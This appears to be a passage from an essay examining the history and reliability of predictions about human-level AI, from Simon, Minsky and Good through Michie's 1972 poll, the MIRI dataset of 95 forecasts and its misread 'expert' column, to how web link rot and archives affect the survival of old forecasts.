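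The context does much less to soften the technical claim. Comparative advantage leaves people something to do even when machines are better at everything, so relying on it doesn't imply that there will be work machines can't do. Simon also repeated the technical claim in the middle of the passage, introducing it with the word "technologically". Muehlhauser is right that "capable" leaves open how well a machine would do the work and at what cost, and Simon may have imagined machines that solved unfamiliar problems slowly and expensively. But in 1980 no machine could do every kind of work a person can do, even at great expense. The forecast failed as a claim about what machines could do, not about how many people would have jobs.

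### "Three to eight years"

The most dramatic of the famous quotations appeared in the 20 November issue of *Life* (1970), in a profile of Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, by the journalist Brad Darrach. He quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Within months it would teach itself to genius level, and soon after that its powers would be "incalculable".

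Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser collected the evidence, mainly from histories of AI. Pamela McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and Daniel Crevier reports that he vehemently denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of Shakey, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

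Darrach misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky" throughout and called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". These slips show carelessness, but they don't show that he misquoted anyone. Other errors are more serious. Darrach wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and instructions, could travel about the moon for months without guidance from the earth, while Crevier says that it could barely manage straight corridors. Darrach also described watching the robot roll down a corridor, look into one room after another and push a ramp into place so that it could reach a block. Raphael said that the team was changing computer systems during the whole visit and never demonstrated anything. If Raphael was right, Darrach invented a scene he claimed to have witnessed, and may have invented a quotation too.

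However, Raphael and Minsky both had reason to distance themselves from an embarrassing article. The best evidence in Minsky's favor would be the rebuttal he wrote when the article was new, before anyone knew how the next eight years would go. Muehlhauser knew of the rebuttal only from McCorduck's description, and asked in 2016 whether anyone still had a copy.

Minsky also said in the 1997 interview that in 1970 he had believed in "realism", which he summed up with a remark by John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. He was recalling this more than 25 years later, and this kind of memory shifts once people know the outcome. Muehlhauser found Minsky quoting the remark in 1981 and McCarthy saying something similar in 1977. McCarthy gave a range of five to five hundred years as early as April 1972, but that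 was still 17 months after the article, and it doesn't show what Minsky believed.

Minsky can be judged without the disputed quotation, because he published other predictions. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He hedged that prediction with "may", and he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote, without hedging, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast was due in the 1990s, and it was wrong. So Minsky was too optimistic even if Darrach made up the whole quotation, though a wrong forecast for the 1990s is much less absurd than one for 1978.

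People who quote the line alone also leave out the doubts in the article. Darrach checked the timetable with other researchers and reported that many found it somewhat wishful. A common reply was "Give us 15 years."

### Good's moving dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, published at least four estimates in eleven years. Muehlhauser found and quoted them. Good expected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better machines, setting off an "explosion" of progress.

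| Published | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, and explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More probable than not before the end of the century |
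| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

Between 1962 and 1970 his best guess moved from 1978 to 1994, so the machine went from 16 years away to 24. The comparison is not exact because his descriptions of the machine differ, but they are similar enough to show that he had become less optimistic.

Good's dates passed without the machine, but they don't all count against him equally. His "more probable than not" in 1965 could have meant 55 per cent, and one failure is weak evidence against a forecast like that. In 1959 he gave his estimate of 20 years on the assumption that somebody would build the brain within 100 years, which he thought "odds on". Anyone grading the 100-year forecast has to wait until 2059.

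A forecaster who learns that the work is going slowly ought to push the date back. But a later writer can then make Good look rash by quoting only his 1962 estimate, or fairly cautious by quoting only the one from 1965. A forecaster who never published a revision would have looked more consistent than Good without being any more accurate.

### What other researchers expected

Simon, Minsky and Good were unusually willing to name dates. The best evidence of what a wider group thought is a 1972 poll, which Michie described in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. As Muehlhauser reports the results, 27 per cent said 20 years or less, 32 per cent said between 20 and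 50, and 42 per cent said more than 50.

The median answer in Michie's survey was fifty years, further off than the median in almost all the surveys since. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this doesn't look like an overly optimistic field, and suggested that public statements tend to be more optimistic than researchers' survey answers.

When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022 without human-level AI, so the largest of the three groups, who had said more than 50 years, were right. The other two groups, together a little under 60 per cent, had expected it too early. This assessment is rough because the poll apparently offered only five answers: 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Someone who expected human-level AI in 35 or 60 years may have chosen 50.

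The poll has other weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said very little about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. By 1972 researchers had also seen some 15 years of slow progress, so their answers can't show what they would have said in 1957, when Simon gave his talk. Michie warned that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of development, and that he could only record samples of opinion.

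Later writers have also misreported the poll. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted the results as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. Converted to percentages, they give 29 per cent for twenty years or less, 31 per cent for fifty and 40 per cent for more than fifty, close to the figures in Muehlhauser's version. Readers who took the reprinted figures as percentages would think only 18 per cent of the field had expected human-level AI within twenty years.

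None of the 62 people polled chose five years, and only one chose ten. If Minsky really said "three to eight years" in 1970, as *Life* quoted him, his forecast was far shorter than most in his field. That makes a misquotation somewhat more likely, though he could have been an outlier. Darrach called 15 years a common reply, but it would also have been a minority view in the poll.

Some well-known scientists had doubted the optimists much earlier. Muehlhauser quotes at length from a 1961 panel discussion in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that attempts to simulate thought on computers had met with only qualified success. Shannon suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

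John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was on the same panel and said he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his picture of the field was almost completely false. Minsky said he would bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He set no deadline, so he could not lose the bet, and Pierce asked, "How long do we have to wait?"

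Scientists like Shannon and Pierce are harder to find in the record. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI would come, and that doubters may have had less reason to write about it. A prediction such as "not soon" also makes a poor quotation. If doubters did write less, the famous predictions are a biased sample of what researchers believed, and the bias began before anyone chose which ones to reprint.

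By the early 1970s some of the founders were openly cautious. In the memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), McCarthy wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme likely to produce it in a specific time. He called progress in the theory "disappointingly slow". His expectations ten years earlier are less clear. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, but Moravec wrote this 25 years later, in 1988.

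Cautious forecasts can serve a purpose, as Simon said his bold ones did, so they aren't necessarily more candid. In June 1972 McCarthy, Michie and others met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. Powell (2023) argues that the participants were disingenuous when they claimed it was too early to speculate about such effects, since they were predicting risks at the same meeting.

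Muehlhauser found few experts after about 1973 who discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. He thinks a second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of that excitement, to warn each other about promising too much again. His account rests on several histories and a search he calls incomplete. If it is right, the founders' predictions are good evidence about the optimists of the 1950s and 1960s, but not about how AI researchers have talked since.

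### Dreyfus and the date of the reader

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in a RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he later expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Roughly, he argued that people grasp what matters in a situation without working through explicit rules, and that programs built from such rules would stall after their first successes.

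Readers have disagreed about Dreyfus ever since. The AI researchers of the time hardly responded, and Muehlhauser found that when they did, they often misrepresented what he had written. McCorduck's history left Muehlhauser with the impression that Dreyfus argued badly, knew little about the field and deserved to be ignored. Other writers viewed him more favourably, including Crevier and, two decades later, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. According to Muehlhauser's summary, they thought Dreyfus had been right about many things, although he overstated some points and took an unhelpful tone.

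Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, because he had little hope for a critique of AI by someone who had written a dissertation on Heidegger. After reading the 1965 report, he decided that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, and "for roughly the right reasons".

He also acknowledged that hindsight could have influenced this verdict, because he would never know what it was like to read the report without knowing how the next 50 years of AI had gone. He guessed that he would have found it compelling in 1965, but said he might instead have assumed that the experts had seen a flaw he couldn't detect, or might never have read a philosopher's attack on prestigious computer scientists.

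He made a similar guess about the whole period. He thought he might well have believed the hype after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, but would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. His tentative guess is plausible, but it is also what hindsight bias would produce. Fischhoff's students likewise believed they would have noticed the important facts about the Gurkha war without knowing who won. Shannon and Pierce are better evidence that a sensible person could have doubted the optimists, because they did so in 1961, when nobody knew the outcome.

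The verdict on Dreyfus also depends on whether a reader thinks he was writing about all digital computers or only those programmed with the methods of the day, in which people wrote out the rules and symbols by hand. Muehlhauser noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer", but elsewhere in the report Dreyfus made clear that he meant only computers programmed this way. Such loose wording was common at the time, and Shannon wrote in a similar way.

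In 2016 this difference was fairly easy to overlook, because computers still did badly at much of what Dreyfus had said they could not do. It is much harder to overlook in 2026. Digital computers now run programs that hold conversations, translate and solve unfamiliar problems, so the broad claim is false. The narrower one has held up well, because the builders of these programs mostly trained them on examples instead of writing out rules. Dreyfus will now seem badly wrong to readers who know only the phrase "digital computer", but he may still impress those who know the whole report.

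Admirers can often defend a failed prediction by deciding later that its author meant something narrower. In this case the narrower reading is fair because it is in the 1965 text. Simon's line about any work a man can do should also be read in context. In the full passage he does not predict the end of human jobs, but he does write that machines would be capable of doing all of them by 1980.

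## A collection of 95 AI predictions and the error found in it

To learn what forecasters usually say, someone has to collect and count every prediction they can find, because writers pick famous quotations for being memorable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and then called the Singularity Institute, funded the best-known attempt. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

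Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala of MIRI analysed the list in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They concluded that predictions tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions look just like everybody else's. The finding about experts rests on a mistake, and the finding about 15 to 25 years is weaker than it sounds.

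### What the 2012 paper found

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to doubt the experts' predictions before they looked at any dates. People judge best when they soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. They also thought that forecasters can often predict when work will be finished if it needs only effort and money, but not if it depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Many predictions assumed that AI would arrive once computers were fast enough.

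To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single date. The pair counted 62 predictions from experts and 33 from non-experts. Among the experts' predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 (39 per cent) of the non-experts'. The graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, and a graph of 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. The experts also disagreed widely, often by 50 years.

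According to a popular explanation, researchers predict AI about 20 years away because that is close enough to make their work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala called their figures weak evidence that experts prefer that range. They found the match between expert and non-expert predictions more damning, because it suggested that both groups arrived at their dates in the same way.

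### The misread column

Grace, of AI Impacts, noticed in 2016 that the spreadsheet behind the paper didn't record who was an expert. It had eight columns for how each forecaster reached a date, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, a mark under "expert authority" meant either that an expert relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts said.

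Armstrong and Sotala apparently took the mark to mean that the forecaster was an expert, and took its absence to mean that the forecaster wasn't. The numbers fit, since exactly 62 of the 95 predictions had the mark and 33 did not. Sotala agreed that this must have been what happened. Both of the groups they compared therefore contained experts and non-experts:

| | Marked "expert authority" (62) | Not marked (33) |
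|---|---|---|
| Prediction by an expert | Gave no reasons beyond personal judgement | Gave a model or an argument |
| Prediction by a non-expert | Relied on experts | Had some other basis |

An AI researcher could thus be counted as a non-expert for explaining a prediction. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on general AI, were counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* profile of Shakey, was counted as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were in both groups, because each had made at least one prediction with the mark and one without it. Grace remarked that it is less surprising that the groups look alike "when they are literally the same people".

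The mistake may not have hidden a large difference between experts and non-experts, though. Grace did not check everyone's background, but saw only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group. If five experts had been listed as non-experts and five non-experts as experts, the difference between the two groups' averages would have shrunk by only about a quarter.

Armstrong responded with a new comparison that used AI Impacts' edited version of the list and its labels for people. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

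| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These groups look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13 per cent for "others" is probably one person. If those counts are right, combining both kinds of AI researcher as experts and everybody else as non-experts puts about 37 per cent of experts and 35 per cent of non-experts in the range of 10 to 25 years. The original finding is then about right on this measure, but only because each combined group mixes a group that favours near dates with one that doesn't.

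The gap between the two kinds of researcher may have little to do with what they know. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it, so AGI research would attract optimists even if nobody in the field had any special insight. Neither comparison can show who is more accurate, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged in 2012. Their broader doubt about experts doesn't depend on the column, because if one AI researcher says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one of them must be far off.

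Grace could find the mistake because the data were public. She didn't remember exactly how she noticed it, but guessed that she had wanted to redo the expert comparison on the edited list and couldn't find a column that divided people up. By then the paper was more than three years old. Somebody had come close to finding the mistake in November 2012, in a forum thread with nearly the same title as the paper, *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*. This participant thought the expert result might be "a little misleading", having seen many non-experts base their predictions on what experts said. Another didn't remember the data that way, and nobody in the thread checked the spreadsheet.

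The finding is still repeated despite the correction, as in the 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues. Language models drafted most of that review and human researchers checked the facts, but anyone could make this mistake, because the 2012 paper has no note about the error and the correction is in a blog post.

### Turning sentences into dates

Few forecasters say "I give it 50 per cent by 2040", so anyone compiling predictions has to convert less precise statements into years. Armstrong published his rules for doing this in *AI timeline prediction data*, along with the spreadsheet. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50 per cent chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjustment. Phrases like "within thirty years" could describe a range or an end date, so he read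 extracts from the source and made a judgement. He also released a copy without his dates and asked other people to assign dates using rules they had settled in advance.

AI Impacts coded the predictions differently, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. It recorded up to two years for each statement. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year for which the statement implies that AI is still less likely than not. Here is how three statements would come out if somebody had made them in 2012:

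| Statement | Armstrong and Sotala's median | Minimum probable year | Maximum improbable year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | 2080, or left out | None | 2080 |
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will arrive within 100 years" | 2062 or 2112 | 2112 | None |

Only the plain date gives the same year under every reading. Armstrong's rules don't mention negative predictions, but he said he never chose a year the forecaster hadn't given, except for midpoints. The sceptic's prediction would therefore be recorded as 2080, though the sceptic might have meant 2300 or never. "Within 100 years" becomes 2062 if the coder reads it as a range starting now, and 2112 if the coder reads it as a deadline. AI Impacts objected that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably don't mean dates 50 years apart.

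AI Impacts pointed out that its own method tends to produce dates later than the ones people have in mind. For example, if someone expects AI by 2020 but an interviewer asks only whether it will exist in 2060, the person will say yes, and AI Impacts will record 2060 as the minimum probable year.

AI Impacts also cleaned up the list, reducing it from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that weren't about general AI, and some data that looked biased. It also removed the summary results of large surveys. Under Armstrong's rules, a poll of dozens of researchers, like the one Michie reported, would count as one prediction, the same as a remark by a single journalist. AI Impacts added a few predictions that the original search had missed. It kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet, most with a reason, so that readers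 can disagree with the choices.

The cleaning left the median of Armstrong's dates at 2030. Changing the coding rule moved it to 2037 for the minimum probable year and 2033 for the maximum improbable year. The average changed much more, from 2040 in the original list to 2046 after the cleaning and 2067 on both new measures, but AI Impacts considers the averages nearly meaningless because a few very distant dates dominate them. One such date in the original list was Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which alone raised the original average by almost two years. He counted himself as a non-expert, and in 2012 he no longer stood by the prediction.

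### Whose predictions they were

The sample was lopsided, which careful coding can't fix. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 remaining predictions by who had made them and found that three groups accounted for about 70 per cent. The earliest AI scientists made 5, all before 1971, and a close circle of futurists who had gathered in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat made 18. Another 23 came from interviews by one blogger, Alexander Kruel.

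He put the rest at 29, which can't be right, because the four groups would then total 75, not 65. The figure is almost certainly a misprint for 19. The three named groups come to 46, which is 71 per cent of 65, in line with his "about 70%", but only 61 per cent of 75. The 29 remains in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, the copy of his essay on the website of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

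Starting in 2011, Kruel interviewed a varied group of experts, 37 by AI Impacts' count, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But they all answered much the same questions at about the same time, so Muehlhauser was tempted to treat the interviews as a survey. Doing so would remove more than a third of the predictions from the list.

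The search also relied on sources with ties to MIRI. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a forum that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been active on the futurists' mailing list. Muehlhauser suspected that people in other circles, such as machine learning researchers, would have found a rather different set of predictions, and he had come across several himself that weren't on the list. He also warned that much of the list was compiled without checking the original sources, which he had often found to differ from later accounts.

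Even a complete search would find only the predictions that people chose to make public. MIRI thought its database was probably biased because people who believed AI was imminent were more likely to predict it publicly. AI Impacts tried to measure this bias by comparing the public statements with surveys, in which similar people were asked for their predictions. It estimated that the survey dates were roughly ten years later.

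That estimate is rough. Of the seven surveys in the comparison, three gave later medians than the matching statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and one gave a median two years earlier. The other three fell inside the range of the statements. The four definite differences average just under ten years, but counting the other three as zero lowers the average to between five and six. But the coding of public statements tends to date their predictions too late, so the true gap could be larger. The direction of the gap seems more certain than its size, and it fits the contrast between the founders' bold public predictions and the answers in Michie's poll.

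### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Sceptics sometimes say that people predict AI will arrive around the time it could save them from dying. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned this into a "law" that forecasters expect AI towards the end of their own lives. He named it the Maes-Garreau law after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau, who had influenced him.

Armstrong and Sotala tested it on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predicted dates were spread evenly from 30 years before the forecaster's expected death to 30 years after, about 18 per cent would fall that close by chance.

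AI Impacts tested the law another way. If it were true, older forecasters should expect AI much sooner than younger ones, with a 60-year-old putting it about 20 years away and a 30-year-old about 50. The correlation between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted was −0.017, where −1 would mean that the number falls perfectly in step with age and 0 that the two are unrelated. A few predictions set centuries ahead could hide a real pattern in a sample this small, but the two tests use different methods and agree.

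They count against the law as Kelly stated it. The looser suspicion that people like to name dates they will live to see is harder to rule out. For example, if forecasters aged 35 and 55 both say "20 years", both can expect to be alive then, even though their answers show no connection with age.

### Is it always 20 years away?

The misread column doesn't affect the cluster, because the two groups together make up the whole list. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years away. That is a large share for a single decade, but nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside it. In Armstrong's later comparison, which used the cleaned list and new coding, the same 36 per cent was spread over a wider range, from 10 to 25 years, so the cluster looks flatter. The median distance in that comparison was 30 years.

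A cluster in one set of predictions can't show, however, that AI has "always" seemed the same number of years away. That number would have to stay the same over the decades. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* tested for this by splitting the list at the year 2000. The earlier and later predictions had a similar spread in how far ahead they looked, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The correlation between when people made a prediction and how far ahead they looked was only 0.13.

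This is weak support for the joke, because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of each other, which is too short a period to test it. Muehlhauser found only three made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. The six from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away. If each had an even chance of falling above or below that median, all six would fall below it about once in 64 times. So the earliest public forecasters probably were more optimistic than later ones, though the researchers in Michie's poll were not.

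Armstrong and Sotala had drawn a stronger conclusion from the 15 failed predictions. These looked like the rest, so they thought recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts spotted a selection effect in this argument. Imagine that forecasters never change their habits, and that in 1985, 1995 and 2005 equal numbers of them say 10, 20 and 30 years. Somebody checks at the end of 2012:

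| Year of prediction | "In 10 years" | "In 20 years" | "In 30 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Failed in 1995 | Failed in 2005 | Open until 2015 |
| 1995 | Failed in 2005 | Open until 2015 | Open until 2025 |
| 2005 | Open until 2015 | Open until 2025 | Open until 2035 |

In the hypothetical example, two thirds of the failures are 10-year predictions and none are 30-year predictions, although people made both equally often, because short predictions fail first. If the failures in the real list had the same mix of short and long predictions as the whole list, forecasters' habits must have changed over time, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. AI Impacts acknowledged that its direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 showed little change. With 15 failures, their resemblance to the whole list may not mean much either way.

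Forecasters who kept predicting AI in 20 years would not necessarily be ignoring the evidence. Suppose that someone thinks AI depends on a breakthrough that has a 3.4 per cent chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it happens within 20 years is then about 50 per cent. If ten years pass without it, the chance for the next 20 years is still about 50 per cent, and an honest forecaster will say "20 years" again. AI Impacts makes the same general point without these numbers. A forecaster who isn't sure of the 3.4 per cent should lower it somewhat after each decade without the breakthrough, so the forecast ought to lengthen gradually towards 25 or 30 years.

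A participant in the 2012 thread had another explanation for the cluster. Experts might have been converging on a date around 2040, and might have made many of their predictions in the same few years because the subject had become popular. Predictions made at about the same time can't show whether forecasters agree on a date or on a number of years ahead. The only test the participant could think of was to wait and see whether experts still predicted a date around 2040 in the 2020s and 2030s.

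For a while, researchers' forecasts did recede with the calendar, but they stayed about 40 years away, twice the distance in the joke. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys from 2016 and 2019 and found that the year by which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance had moved from 2058 to 2060. The distance then shrank quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median in another series of surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047, and that by early 2026 prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates fell from 50 years away to five.

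## How predictions disappear, and what preserves them

The list of 95 AI predictions could include only those that still existed somewhere. Most newer predictions start out as emails, posts or web pages. The author or the site's owner may delete a page, or the page may move to another address, which breaks the old link. Somebody may also change the wording without marking the change. Many other views never reach a page because people voice them only in private.

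If people delete or reword the predictions that embarrass them, the ones that remain make forecasters look better than they were. Losing pages at random would leave graders with fewer predictions but roughly the same mixture of good and bad ones.

### How fast web pages vanish

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears*. In October 2023 the researchers tried to open almost a million pages collected since 2013 by Common Crawl, which copies large parts of the web. A quarter of the pages were gone, including 38 per cent of those from 2013. In most cases the website still worked and only the page was missing. The researchers counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine unambiguous error codes, so the true share may be higher. They did not check whether the surviving pages still had the same text.

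A text can sometimes be found again after a link to it stops working. *Evaluating Methods to Rediscover Missing Web Pages from the Web Infrastructure* (2009) cites an early check of links in computer science papers from the 1990s, which found that between 23 and 53 per cent no longer worked. After a partly manual search, the researchers still couldn't find 3 per cent. But an old blog comment is probably harder to find again than material that academics cite.

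A blog post, *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024), criticised Pew for leaving out the archives built to deal with this problem. The best known is the Wayback Machine, a collection of dated copies of web pages that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, has built up since 1996. The Archive's researchers later searched it for Pew's pages and for a sample of links from the New York Times, and *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) gives the results.

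| Sample | Dead | Dead, but copied by the Archive | Dead, with no copy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5.4 million addresses in Pew's data | 26% | 16% | 10% |
| General web pages, 2013 to 2023 | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| General web pages from 2013 only | 38% | 15% | 23% |
| Links in New York Times articles from 2013 | 40% | 38% | 2% |

The last row overstates the Archive's coverage, because the researchers took the links from articles the Archive had already copied. Pages from the last three years of Pew's sample also appear unusually well preserved, because the Archive had taken in recent data from Common Crawl, where Pew got its sample. The figures for 2013 are therefore the best guide to what happens to older pages.

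The Archive's own summary misstates this result, giving the share of dead pages rescued as roughly 15 per cent. That figure is the rescued pages as a share of all pages from 2013, including those still online. The Archive had copied 38 per cent of the dead pages from 2013, and about 60 per cent of the dead pages in the full data. Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* repeats the mistake, which makes the Archive look less useful than it is.

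If AI forecasts disappear as often as other web pages, a ten-year forecast published on an ordinary page in 2013 had a 38 per cent chance of being offline when it came due, and a 23 per cent chance of having no copy in the Wayback Machine either.

Social media posts disappear faster. Pew tracked nearly five million tweets from spring 2023, and by mid-June 18 per cent were no longer visible. In 60 per cent of these cases, the whole account had been suspended, deleted or made private. In the other 40 per cent, or about 7 per cent of all the tweets, the user had deleted the individual tweet. Those deletions are the most likely to hide a failed prediction, but Pew didn't study why people made them. The missing tweets also tended to come from newer accounts with few followers, so a collection of old tweets will over-represent established accounts.

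### Mailing lists, blogs and forums

Many of the futurists in the list of 95 argued on the Extropians mailing list, which the Extropy Institute started in the 1990s. Its members included Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson. The institute no longer exists and its website barely works, but the messages have survived. Wei Dai, one of the original participants, hosts an index of them, and another site offers all the data for download. The post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* announced a searchable site, built with the AI model Claude, that has about 256,000 messages.

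The text and dates of mailing-list messages survive, but people chatting by email seldom give probabilities. Mailing lists have one advantage over web pages, which is that every subscriber receives a copy, so an author who later regrets a message can't quietly reword it everywhere.

SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was a mailing list for discussing superintelligent AI and similar subjects. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. When people later discussed shutting the list down, the Wayback Machine had its archive only up to February 2009, and one person noted that the domain name alone would cost at least eight dollars a year indefinitely. Wei Dai now hosts a copy of the SL4 site too, so one volunteer is largely responsible for the survival of both lists. The site also describes a chat room, less formal than the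 list, whose predictions are lost unless somebody saved a log.

A surviving text can still be hard to find. In the same discussion, someone complained that Wei Dai's own writing was scattered across five lists and forums.

Blog posts have mostly survived because people copied them elsewhere. The forum LessWrong began in 2009 with posts that Yudkowsky had written for the blog Overcoming Bias. In 2013 MIRI published an ebook of his 2008 debate with Hanson about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Readers can also find LessWrong posts, such as *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, on a second site, GreaterWrong. A site like this helps when the original is down, but it protects less against edits and deletions if it keeps updating its copies from the original.

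A link can keep working but lead to the wrong site, as MIRI's changes of web address show. Its site was at singinst.org from 2000, moved to singularity.org in June 2012, and moved again to intelligence.org in February 2013. By August 2013 a different organisation, Singularity University, was running singularity.org. Someone who follows a link in a footnote from late 2012 may therefore reach a working page unrelated to MIRI. A test like Pew's, which looks for error codes, would count that link as working.

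### Prediction sites

Forecasting sites should leave better records because they prompt users for a deadline and a number. Three of the older sites have closed or fallen out of use, and how much a grader can recover from them depends largely on how each one displayed its forecasts.

Foresight Exchange, a play-money market that began in 1994, let users trade claims that paid out if a stated event happened, so a price of 30 cents on the dollar meant roughly a 30 per cent chance. Intrade, an Irish company, ran a similar market with real money, mostly on politics, until it stopped trading in March 2013. An archived copy of a market page can preserve the wording of the claim and the price on the day the copy was made. Prices on other days are lost unless the page included a readable history or somebody saved the trading data. Researchers obtained individual Intrade trades from the last two weeks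 of the 2012 presidential race, but these are a small part of the company's trades. A market price also combines many people's trades, so it doesn't show what any one trader believed.

On PredictionBook, a simpler site launched in 2008, a user typed in a prediction and a due date, and anyone could add a probability under their own user name. The page listed these estimates with their dates, so one good copy of it preserves the text, the dates and the probabilities. But users chose their own wording, and many predictions had no resolution criteria beyond a single sentence.

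### Research bodies that closed or changed their names

The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong had worked, in April 2024, but pages from its website have outlasted it. One of them, with a 2025 copyright notice, is for the 2014 paper on famous AI predictions by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh. It gives only the citation and a posting date of December 2015, so a reader who took that as the paper's date would be off by more than a year. The paper is safe because a journal published it, but blog posts and working papers that existed only on an institute's own site are at greater risk.

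When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it carried over its old articles and added a note about its former name. Muehlhauser's essay on long-range forecasting is also still available at the old address, below a server error message.

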